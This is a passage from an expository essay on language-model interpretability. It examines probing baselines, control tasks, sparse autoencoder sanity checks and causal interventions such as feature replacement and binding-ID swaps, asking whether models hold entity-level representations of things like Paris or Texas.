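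Much of the remaining advantage came from identifying which entity a name refers to. A static embedding has only one vector for "Paris", whether the text means Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. If the texts mentioned the two equally often, the prediction with the smallest average squared error would be halfway between them, in the Atlantic Ocean. Static vectors for Wikipedia entities, which give each city its own vector, matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

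Association seems able to supply the coordinates. However, the Wikipedia vectors did well because someone had already worked out which entity each name referred to, whereas the language model had to do that itself. Being able to get from an ambiguous name to the right entity seems more relevant to reference than encoding coordinates.

### How much the spelling gives away

A probe can also pick up clues from the name itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a program could predict the same places and dates from spelling alone, using counts of strings of two to four characters. He calls this score the floor. He then calculated how much of the gap between the floor and the highest possible score the published probes had closed:

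$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

He set the ceiling to 1. For world places and the largest Llama 2 model, this gives $(0.91 - 0.61)/(1 - 0.61) \approx 0.77$.

| Data | Spelling alone ($R^2$) | Llama 2 7B ($R^2$) | Llama 2 70B ($R^2$) | Gap closed by 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
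| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

Spelling does surprisingly well because some of the names contain obvious clues, such as "Iowa's Dallas County" or the name of a New York borough. At the scale of the world or the United States, the model clearly adds information that the spelling lacks. Within New York City, the smaller model does worse than spelling and the larger one does about as well, so those scores are not evidence that either model has a street-level map.

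A score above this floor could still reflect association, because Llama 2 was trained on an enormous amount of text about these places, while the spelling program had only the probe's training data. Such a score shows that the model's training contributed something. Testing whether that contribution goes beyond co-occurrence requires a comparison with static embeddings.

Garg found an even higher baseline for probes that decode a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. A program that used only the words of the conversation was 92 to 98% accurate, compared with 94 to 98% for the probes. Earlier researchers had taken the probes' accuracy as evidence that a chatbot has an internal model of its user. Garg says these conversations can neither establish nor rule out such a model, because they were role-plays written to reveal the attributes.

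The categories researchers choose can matter as much as the controls. In the board game Othello, a move can flip some of the opponent's discs, which changes their colour. Garg re-examined a network that had learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was 74% accurate, which is worse than the 80% achieved by assuming that every disc keeps its original colour. A linear probe that used the categories "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, was 99% accurate, compared with a baseline of 81%. The network did keep track of the flips, but in categories that a spectator probably wouldn't have tried first. Rhee's term "machine-specific" allows for such categories, so a failed probe for "Paris" would be weak evidence that a model has no structure for the city.

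### Control tasks

A probe may also learn the answers from its training labels, using the activations only to recognise each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

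Suppose the real task is to say whether a town is in France or Texas, and the training and test sentences mention the same 200 towns. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin once for each town, so that Lyon might be "heads" in every sentence and Dallas "tails". Two probes could give these results:

| Probe | Country | Coin flip | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
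| Linear probe | 91% | 58% | 33 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but it could have got most of that accuracy by memorising a label for each of the 200 towns. The linear probe memorises badly, so its 91% is better evidence that the activations separate French towns from Texan ones. Hewitt and Liang found a similar reversal in ELMo, an older language model. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

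Control tasks help only when the same words appear in training and testing. A probe can't predict the coin flip for a town it has never seen, so if all the test towns are new, every probe will score about 50% on the control task, and selectivity will add no information beyond accuracy on the real task. Control tasks therefore don't address the problem with decoding coordinates for new places, where a probe may succeed by using patterns in spelling or co-occurrence that also hold for those places.

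Researchers also dispute what accuracy on the control task measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that this accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Random labels are easier to learn from activations that clearly separate individual words, so a probe could look unselective partly because the model is good at distinguishing words.

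Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, suggested instead measuring how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Random labels take many bits even if a probe can eventually memorise them. Hewitt and Liang recommended adjusting a probe until it is as selective as possible, but Voita and Titov argue that their measure makes this unnecessary.

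### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for categories without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $x$ from a large set of directions $d_j$, while using only a few of them at a time:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

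The number $z_j$ is the strength of direction $j$ in this activation, and $b$ is a constant vector. The first term of the loss $L$ penalises errors in rebuilding $x$, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers call these directions "features".

There are usually far more features than numbers in the activation, which is possible because few features are active together. With activations of two numbers, for example, an autoencoder could use the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. It would rebuild $(-1.2, -1.6)$ as twice the third direction, and $(3, 0)$ as three times the first. The superposition hypothesis is that language models themselves pack many features into fewer dimensions in this way.

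Researchers then have to work out what the features mean. They often have another language model read passages where a feature is active and write a description of it. That model then uses the description to judge which words in new passages activate the feature. If it does well, the feature gets a high interpretability score. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Rhee cites came from a sparse autoencoder. Whether such a feature is evidence that the network represents the bridge depends on whether features can score highly even when the network has learned nothing.

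### Features in networks that nobody has trained

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In many cases, the autoencoders' interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random versions. The gap was larger for the smallest models, but the scores overlapped for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

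They also tried a version of the trained model that received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that "Paris" had no consistent input vector. Its scores were close to chance. This suggests that random networks score highly because they still convert the same word into similar activations each time, which lets an autoencoder find a direction for that word. A language model will then correctly describe the feature as "the word Paris", even though the untrained network has learned nothing about the city.

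In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to them. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing facts through the features, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

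Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to see whether autoencoders would find them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. If real models are similar, autoencoders may miss most people and places, because most of them come up rarely in text.

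Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores fail to show whether autoencoders learn anything from trained models. They found that features in random networks mostly respond to one token or a handful at every depth, while features in later layers of trained networks respond to a wider range. A feature for the French capital should have this wider range, since it should respond to both "Paris" and "the city where the Louvre stands".

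Reproducibility is a useful check alongside interpretability scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretability scores for a random version of GPT-2, but the random network's features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random starting point.

A simpler method may produce fewer false positives. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of a model's activations, without training an autoencoder. The same search found no features in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B. On an untrained Mistral 7B, an unsupervised search produced one result out of 200, which responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

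The comparison by Korznikov and colleagues also has a weakness. In the restricted autoencoder that matched the normal one on interpretability, directions could move away from their random starting points until the cosine similarity fell to 0.8. A direction of length 1 with a component of 0.8 along its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, which leaves quite a lot of room for learning. The result still shows that the tests are too easy, but it doesn't show that random directions do as well as learned ones.

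### Deciding in advance what would count as a false positive

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat claims like these as statistical inferences and test them against explicit null hypotheses. Here, a null hypothesis is a specific network or dataset that lacks the structure in question, such as a fully random network, a network with random parameters in only one block of layers, an earlier snapshot from training, or a dataset with shuffled labels.

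To get a p-value, a researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test takes fairly little compute. It doesn't measure effect size, and a trained network could reach that p-value by beating all 20 random ones by only a percentage point or two.

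*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many proposed improvements to interpretability methods, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are already statistical remedies. This is its response to people who think the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

An untrained network is too weak a baseline for testing referential organisation. It has no word associations, so a trained network that had learned only associations would easily outperform it. Static embeddings are a better baseline because they contain these associations but have no mechanism for picking out the right entity in context.

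Null hypotheses also don't solve what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the deeper problem: several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a probe perfectly separates sentences about Paris, France from sentences about Paris, Texas. Its direction might represent the French city, but it might also represent Europe, old buildings or the French language, since any of these would produce the same labels. The researcher can narrow down the explanations by adding sentences about Lyon, Rome and French speakers in Texas, but how specific the probe becomes depends on which alternatives those sentences rule out.

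### Which of the five criteria decoding can meet

Decoding can meet the first criterion, because "decodable" means that a probe succeeds on new sentences. It can also meet the criterion about controls if the control tests the rival explanation.

Probes can provide some evidence of stability across expressions if researchers train them on one kind of expression and test them on another. Garg describes a test of this type for true and false statements, in which probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a program that used only the wording was at chance. An equivalent test for entities would train a probe on sentences that say "Paris" and test it on sentences that say "the city where the Louvre stands", with Lyon and Paris, Texas, among the alternatives. Association could still account for some of the transfer.

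Researchers can test for persistence by probing for the entity at later positions in the text. Finding it there would be informative, but failing to find it would be only weak evidence against persistence, because attention can still retrieve the information from an earlier position.

Decoding cannot meet the criterion of use, as Paperno warns. If the later layers ignore the direction $w$ that separates the two cities, the model will write the same text whatever the value along $w$, but the probe will be just as accurate.

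## Interventions on entities the model learned in training

Rhee gives interventions more weight than decoding because changing an activation can show whether the model uses it. The main interventions are steering, ablation and replacement, and they differ a lot in how precisely a researcher can predict the resulting output.

### Steering, ablation and replacement

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", the model presumably has to identify the animal as a spider, even though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

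Suppose that activations contain only three numbers, and that the model has a spider direction $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ and an ant direction $v_a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The activation after the prompt contains three units of spider, one unit of ant, and a third number that carries something unrelated:

$$h = 3\,v_s + 1\,v_a + (0, 0, 2) = (3.6,\ 0.8,\ 2)$$

| Intervention | Calculation | New activation |
|---|---|---|
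| Steering: add more of a direction | $h + 5\,v_s$ | $(8.6,\ 0.8,\ 2)$ |
| Ablation: remove a direction | $h - \langle h, v_s \rangle\, v_s$ | $(0,\ 0.8,\ 2)$ |
| Replacement: exchange two amounts | $h - 2\,v_s + 2\,v_a$ | $(2.8,\ 2.4,\ 2)$ |

Steering tests whether strengthening a direction in the model's activations is enough to push the output towards a subject. But it can produce activations that never occur with ordinary text, and the output may then reveal little about how the model normally works.

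Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction. In the example, it removes too much because the ant and spider directions overlap, so the component along the ant direction also falls by 0.6. A wrong answer after ablation could also come from general damage to the model.

Replacing one entity's state with another's allows a specific prediction. If the model uses its spider state to find the number of legs, replacing it with the ant state should produce "6". The answer "ant" would suggest that the direction only promotes a word, and "many" would suggest that the intervention damaged the model's computation. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the spider and ant directions in Sonnet 4.5, its top answer changed from "8" to "6".

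### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian and other languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had learned its features from text alone. A feature that detected only the English name would not respond to photographs, so these responses are good evidence of stability across expressions.

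Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly released a version of the model with the feature turned up. When someone asked this version how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

Rhee calls the feature an "internal handle for an entity". The model receives the bridge's name as several tokens, none of which means the bridge on its own, but the whole name activates a single feature. Amplifying that feature changes what the model writes in many contexts, so he thinks it must be more than an association between words that often occur together.

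One of his supporting points is weak. He notes that once the bridge is the subject, "Gate" is very likely after "Golden", and "Bridge" after "Golden Gate", and he takes this to illustrate an active profile constraining the output. But a program that only counts word sequences would favour the same words.

The feature could instead be a topic direction, which raises the probability of everything connected with the bridge, such as fog, suspension cables and San Francisco. A topic direction would also respond to Greek passages about the bridge and photographs of it. Amplifying it would make the model bring up the bridge when nobody had asked about it, as in the answer about the toll. Claude's claim to be the bridge fits a handle slightly better, because the bridge replaces the thing the question asks about. But the feature was amplified to ten times its normal maximum, so it is hard to draw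 conclusions from the exact wording.

A better experiment would use two entities with nearly the same topic. The Bay Bridge also starts in San Francisco, and it opened only about six months before the Golden Gate Bridge, but it leads to Oakland instead of Marin County. A researcher could take the sentence "She left San Francisco by the Bay Bridge", replace the state for that bridge with the state for the Golden Gate Bridge at its normal strength, and ask several questions:

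- Where did she arrive? A handle predicts that the answer changes from Oakland to Marin County.
- In which year did the bridge open? The answer should change from 1936 to 1937.
- What is the capital of California? The answer should not change.

If the feature is only a topic direction, either the first two answers should mostly stay the same, since the topic has hardly changed, or the Golden Gate Bridge should appear in answers where it doesn't belong. The topic could be narrow enough to give the right year and destination for one bridge and not for its neighbour, but it would then function as a handle, and whether to call it a topic or a handle would be a question of terminology.

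### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in BERT at the level of single neurons, meaning individual numbers inside the feed-forward networks. They gave BERT several wordings of each fact with a blank to fill in, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right word, and kept the neurons that contributed for most of the wordings. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 30% on average, and doubling them raised it by about as much.

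Rhee thinks this is in one respect stronger evidence than the bridge feature, because a fact can be reached through different wordings, whereas a fixed name is a single string. He claims only that a widely distributed relation can be observed and changed at these neurons, not that a fact is stored in a single neuron.

His examples don't quite support the claim about wordings. He treats "Paris is the capital of ___" and "The capital city of France is ___" as variants of one prompt, but the answer to the first is France and the answer to the second is Paris, and because of the reversal curse a model may get only one of them right. Neurons that served both directions would be good evidence of a shared structure for the fact. Neurons that serve two wordings of the same question are weaker evidence, because both wordings usually contain "Paris" and "capital", and an association between those words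 and "France" would be enough to explain the result.

Niu and colleagues (2024) made a similar criticism in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same methods to grammar and found neurons they could edit to change, for example, whether the model chose "this" or "these" before a noun. The rule that "these" goes with plural nouns is a pattern in English, not a fact about an entity, so the method evidently finds patterns of words as readily as facts. Edited facts also carried over poorly to the reversed relation and to synonyms. In terms of the five criteria, the model uses knowledge neurons, but there is little evidence that they are stable across expressions.

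Changing a fact by editing part of a network does not prove that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared how well editing each layer rewrote a fact with the results of causal tracing, a different way of locating facts. In causal tracing, a researcher adds noise to the name in a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activation at one layer at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The layers where restoring the activation helped most were not reliably the best ones to edit. After controlling for which layer was edited, the paper found that the tracing results predicted almost nothing about editing success.

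This makes sense if information about the fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, because an edit at any of those layers could then change the answer, wherever the fact is stored. A successful edit therefore shows that the model's answer depends on what happens at that layer, but not that the model stores its record of Paris there.

### Replacing Texas

The Dallas test comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have produced this answer by direct association, since "Dallas", "state" and "capital" often occur near "Austin". Or it could have first got from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to its capital.

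Lindsey and colleagues traced which features contributed to the answer. They found a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", along with a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to be using both routes. They then tested the Texas features by replacing them:

1. They ran the model on the Dallas prompt and identified the features that stood for Texas.
2. They ran it on a matching prompt about Oakland and identified the features that stood for California.
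3. They ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones.

The model now answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". The test also worked with places that are not American states, with features for British Columbia producing "Victoria" and those for the Byzantine Empire producing "Constantinople". Some replacements needed a stronger intervention than others.

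Association with the words of the prompt explains these answers poorly. The prompt still contained "Dallas", "state" and "capital", which favoured "Austin" as much as before, and nothing in it favoured "Sacramento" or "Constantinople". A program that went straight from the prompt's words to the next word would also have no intermediate representation of Texas for a researcher to replace.

General damage doesn't explain the pattern either. If the damage made the model name one of the fifty state capitals at random, it would give both Sacramento for California and Atlanta for Georgia only once in $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ attempts on average.

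But association could come in later. "California" and "Sacramento" often occur together, so the features taken from the Oakland prompt might carry some of the answer. The replacement would then insert "Sacramento" directly, without a second step from the state to its capital. To rule this out, researchers need to know when the replacement takes effect and whether the same replacement also gives the right answers to other questions.

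### One replacement, many questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested both of these points. They found their directions with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model outputs at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and a thousand ordinary prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \qquad t' \geq t$$

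Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position. Combining $J_\ell$ with a token's output vector $e_v$ gives the direction $J_\ell^\top e_v$, which on average makes the model more likely to produce that token. Averaging favours directions that generally make a word available over directions that happened to produce it in one context.

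The lens can only read activations. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applied it to a small open Gemma model with 34 layers as the model processed the start of a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24. *J-Space* also notes that such a list looks convincing partly because we already know the answer, so the replacements are more important evidence.

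Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider and replaced the unspoken intermediate with a random alternative of the same kind. In a second experiment, they made the same replacement in four different questions. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. They repeated this with other countries and with months, animals and number words.

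| Experiment | Model | Predicted answer came top |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Two-step questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Two-step questions | Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Same replacement, different questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 192 (40%) |
| The same at double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 101 of 192 (53%) |

Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the replacements were inserting the answer directly by comparing them with replacements of the answer itself. If the ant direction worked only because it also partly encoded "6", both replacements should take effect at the same depth in the network. But replacing the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

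The second experiment is a closer test of referential organisation because it checks whether one state is used to answer many questions, as Yetman thought a representation should be. The results for France and China are impressive, but at normal strength the replacement failed more often than it worked across all the categories. It failed mainly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers in some other format that the lens doesn't capture. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the strong claim still comes mainly from a few countries.

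### A decodable state and the part the model uses

In the same work, Gurnee and colleagues directly measured how far a decodable state can differ from the part that the model uses. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a probe for the unspoken intermediate without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues. They then split each probe direction into a remainder and a part made of up to 25 lens directions, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the probe direction's variance.

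Replacing only the small part of the activation changed the answer as predicted on 61% of trials. Replacing only the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so on 28%. That rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values, so the remainder's effect mostly depended on later layers recreating those directions. A probe could therefore identify the intermediate accurately while relying mostly on parts of the activation that had little effect of their own on the answer.

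Which part matters also depends on the task. In an experiment with eight passages, researchers replaced the model's internal representation of each passage's language with that of another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. It also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and gave the pre-euro currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect an inserted French sentence.

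So the model must have carried information about the language in more than one form. If entities work the same way, a model may not organise its information about Paris as a single record. Replacing one state might change its answers to direct questions about the city, while it still described the streets of Paris. If a replacement did not change the model's behaviour on a task, that would show only that the task relied on something other than the replaced state.

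Ablation gave similar results. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero. Scores on multiple-choice questions and on finding an answer in a supplied passage hardly changed, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. However, trivia answers and summaries also got worse, so the effect was not confined to questions with a hidden intermediate step.

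### Half one country and half another

A further experiment tested what happens when the input is ambiguous between two entities. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two:

$$(1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the input was an equal mixture of, say, France and China. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as $\alpha$ increased. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, the activation stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other at a threshold. The pattern held across sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences.

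We would expect this result from a model that organises information by entity, since a sentence about a visit to one country is not half about France and half about China, while topics can blend more easily. But a simpler process that matches a distorted input to the nearest familiar word could also produce it, and a model might do that with "red" and "blue" as well. The two countries also had different names. A test using "Paris" could keep the name constant and mix the evidence in the surrounding sentences, for example by gradually adding clues about Texas. If the activation at "Paris" switched abruptly from one city to the other, matching to the nearest word couldn't explain it.

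### Criticism and replication

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, proposed a rival explanation for the two-step results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It may have a general direction for French things, $f$, which gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries, $n$, and "Paris" when combined with a direction for capital cities, $k$. If $g$ is the direction for Chinese things, then replacing France with China turns Paris into Beijing by simple addition:

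$$\text{Paris} + (\text{China} - \text{France}) = (f + k) + (g + n) - (f + n) = g + k = \text{Beijing}$$

On this account, the model separately computes that the answer should be French and that it should be a capital, and adds the two results to produce Paris. It never looks up the capital of France. The same kind of addition would change the answer from Austin to Sacramento in the Dallas test.

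Nanda doubts that France and Paris both work through a shared French direction in Claude. If they did, replacing either should be about equally effective, but in the middle layers replacing the intermediate step worked much better than replacing the answer. Overall, he finds the evidence that models store intermediate steps convincing.

Nanda and his colleagues got less clear results when they tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts to compute the lens. Replacing the intermediate had some effect on two-step questions, but replacing the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, and that pairs like France and Paris were related by simple addition. The experiments on other languages replicated, but those on rhyme and arithmetic did not, either because of some error or because the model was weaker. Outsiders can't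 easily repeat the original experiments on Claude because it is a closed model.

The evidence against simple addition is therefore fairly good for Claude and poor for Qwen. Replacing one French city with another would be a stricter test for both. If the model has to name the river that runs through the city with the Louvre, replacing Paris with Lyon should change the answer from the Seine to the Rhône. Both cities are French, so a general French direction could not produce that change.

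A more basic limitation is that each lens direction belongs to one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of "photo", which could indicate the concept of photoperiodism or another word that begins the same way. The same is true of names. "Paris" has one lens direction, so finding it active would not show whether the model was representing the city in France or the one in Texas. Replacing it with "London" could not show which city it was either. The lens can still help if other words that appear alongside "Paris", such as "France" or "Texas", make clear which city it is.

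Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and concluded that its readings amount to predictions of a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text. If so, the lens may be poorly suited to testing persistence, because it might not show an entity that won't appear in the text again for several paragraphs. Their analysis does not undermine the successful replacements, and they report that a modified version of the lens reads intermediate concepts better.

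A LessWrong post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, found that the lens predicted upcoming words worse than a simpler method at almost every layer of two small GPT-2 models. This is weak evidence against the results on Claude, because the writer, a self-described beginner, tested only how well the lens reads out words and made no replacements. Gurnee and colleagues also designed the lens to find concepts that the model may never write.

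### Whether tone is part of reference

Rhee adds interventions on emotion concepts to those on the bridge feature and the knowledge neurons. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports internal representations of these concepts that applied across many contexts and changed a model's behaviour when steered. Rhee does not think this shows that models feel anything. He argues that emotional tone belongs to reference because it helps determine what a passage is about and how it should continue. For example, a sentence about a death can console, accuse or just report, and a sentence about Paris can be nostalgic or fearful in tone.

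Treating tone as part of reference stretches reference too far. Frege separated tone from both sense and reference. "Dog" and "cur" can refer to the same animal, although only "cur" expresses contempt for it. Similarly, a nostalgic sentence and a frightened one can both be about the capital of France, and if one of them gives the wrong name for the city's river, it is still about that city, but false.

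Tone can still be a clue to what a word refers to without being part of its reference. If a friend texts "Paris was terrifying" after a week of tornado warnings in Texas, the fear makes it a little more likely that they mean Paris, Texas. The word "tornado" would also be a clue, but tornadoes are not part of what "Paris" refers to.

An experiment could test whether a model separates tone from referent. A researcher would steer a passage about Paris, France, towards fear and then ask the model which river runs through the city. If the description became more fearful and the answer remained the Seine, the steering would have changed the tone and kept the referent. If the answer changed to a river in Texas, fear would have acted as a cue for the wrong city. In either case, the fear direction itself would not be organised by entity, because the same direction would apply to cities, dogs and exams.

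## Interventions on entities introduced in a text

In the interventions on Texas and France, associations learned in training might have supplied part of the answer. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by making up the facts. Suppose a prompt states "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then asks who loves pie. The answer is Ann, but the training text links pie to Ann no more than to Pete. The model therefore has to link items that appear together in the prompt so that it can later retrieve one from the other, a process researchers call binding.

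The same words can also form "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam", which makes Pete the right answer. A program that only adds word vectors, like the one that got "France" and "Lamar" right earlier, would give the same answer to both prompts.

Invented pairings don't rule out every surface rule. A program could answer both questions by finding "pie" and copying the nearest name before it. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) includes a sentence on which such rules fail: "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." France is the nearest country to both names, so a program that picked the nearest country would be wrong about Bob.

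### Binding IDs

In Feng and Steinhardt's main task, the prompt contains the statement that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. The model learned in training that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok, but it can only get the link between Bob and Thailand from the prompt, so that information must be in its activations, not its parameters.

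Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives Alice and France one label and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose label matches Bob's. They call these labels binding IDs and tested for them with interchange interventions on a Llama model with 30 billion parameters:

1. They ran the model on the prompt about Alice and Bob and saved its activations at every layer.
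2. They ran it on a prompt of the same form about other people and countries, where the first country might be Italy.
3. They replaced the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", kept all the other saved activations fixed, and asked the question.

If each activation carries only its own content and a label, the substituted activation for "Italy" should carry the label for the first pair. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Rome, and its answer about Bob should stay the same. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorisability, and their results matched these predictions. When they replaced the activations for the first person and country together, the model gave the new city for the new person and assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the cities when asked about Alice.

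Feng and Steinhardt also predicted position independence, meaning that the model finds the country by its label, not by its position in the text. In these models, attention adds information about position separately at each layer, so a researcher can change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two people past each other in this way, and then the two countries. The model's answers barely changed. Countries that appeared to come later became slightly more probable whichever person the question was about, which looks like a general bias towards recent text.

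The most convincing test changed only the labels. Suppose the activation for country $a$ in pair $k$ is the sum of a vector for the country and a vector for the label:

$$\text{activation}(a, k) = f(a) + b(k) \qquad \Delta = b(2) - b(1)$$

Averaged over many prompts, the countries in first and second place are about the same, so subtracting the average activation in first place from the average in second place leaves roughly $\Delta$. Adding $\Delta$ at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange the two labels without altering either country. Feng and Steinhardt did this for countries, for people, and for both:

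| Labels exchanged | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 3% |
| People | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 97% | 99% |

The percentages show how often the model still preferred the original answer. The intervention reversed the pairing almost every time, and exchanging both sets of labels restored it. Adding random vectors of the same size had no effect. If the intervention had only damaged the model, the model would have chosen between the two cities at random and kept the original answer about half the time.

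The labels don't seem to depend on what the text is about. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in the capitals task, then added labels estimated from other kinds of text. Labels from sentences about favourite fruits brought accuracy back to 80%, and labels from sentences about coloured shapes brought it to 71%. Labels from the capitals task itself gave 88%, while random vectors gave 31%, close to the 33% expected by chance with three pairs. Labels from a task with longer biographies gave only 47%.

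So the model appears to have a general way of recording which things go together. But a label that works equally well for Alice and a green square carries no information about Alice. Any information the model has about her must be in the rest of the activation or in other activations with the same label.

Models can also record pairings without binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt gave another model a list such as "C: Negative, A: Positive" and asked it to classify a film review by letter. The activations at the end of "Negative" held both the word and its letter, with no separate label connecting them.

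### Three routes to one answer

Two or three pairs are easy to keep apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and asked what kind of information the model uses to find the right item. They compared three mechanisms:

- *Positional:* the model records that the answer is in, say, the second group, and retrieves the item from that group.
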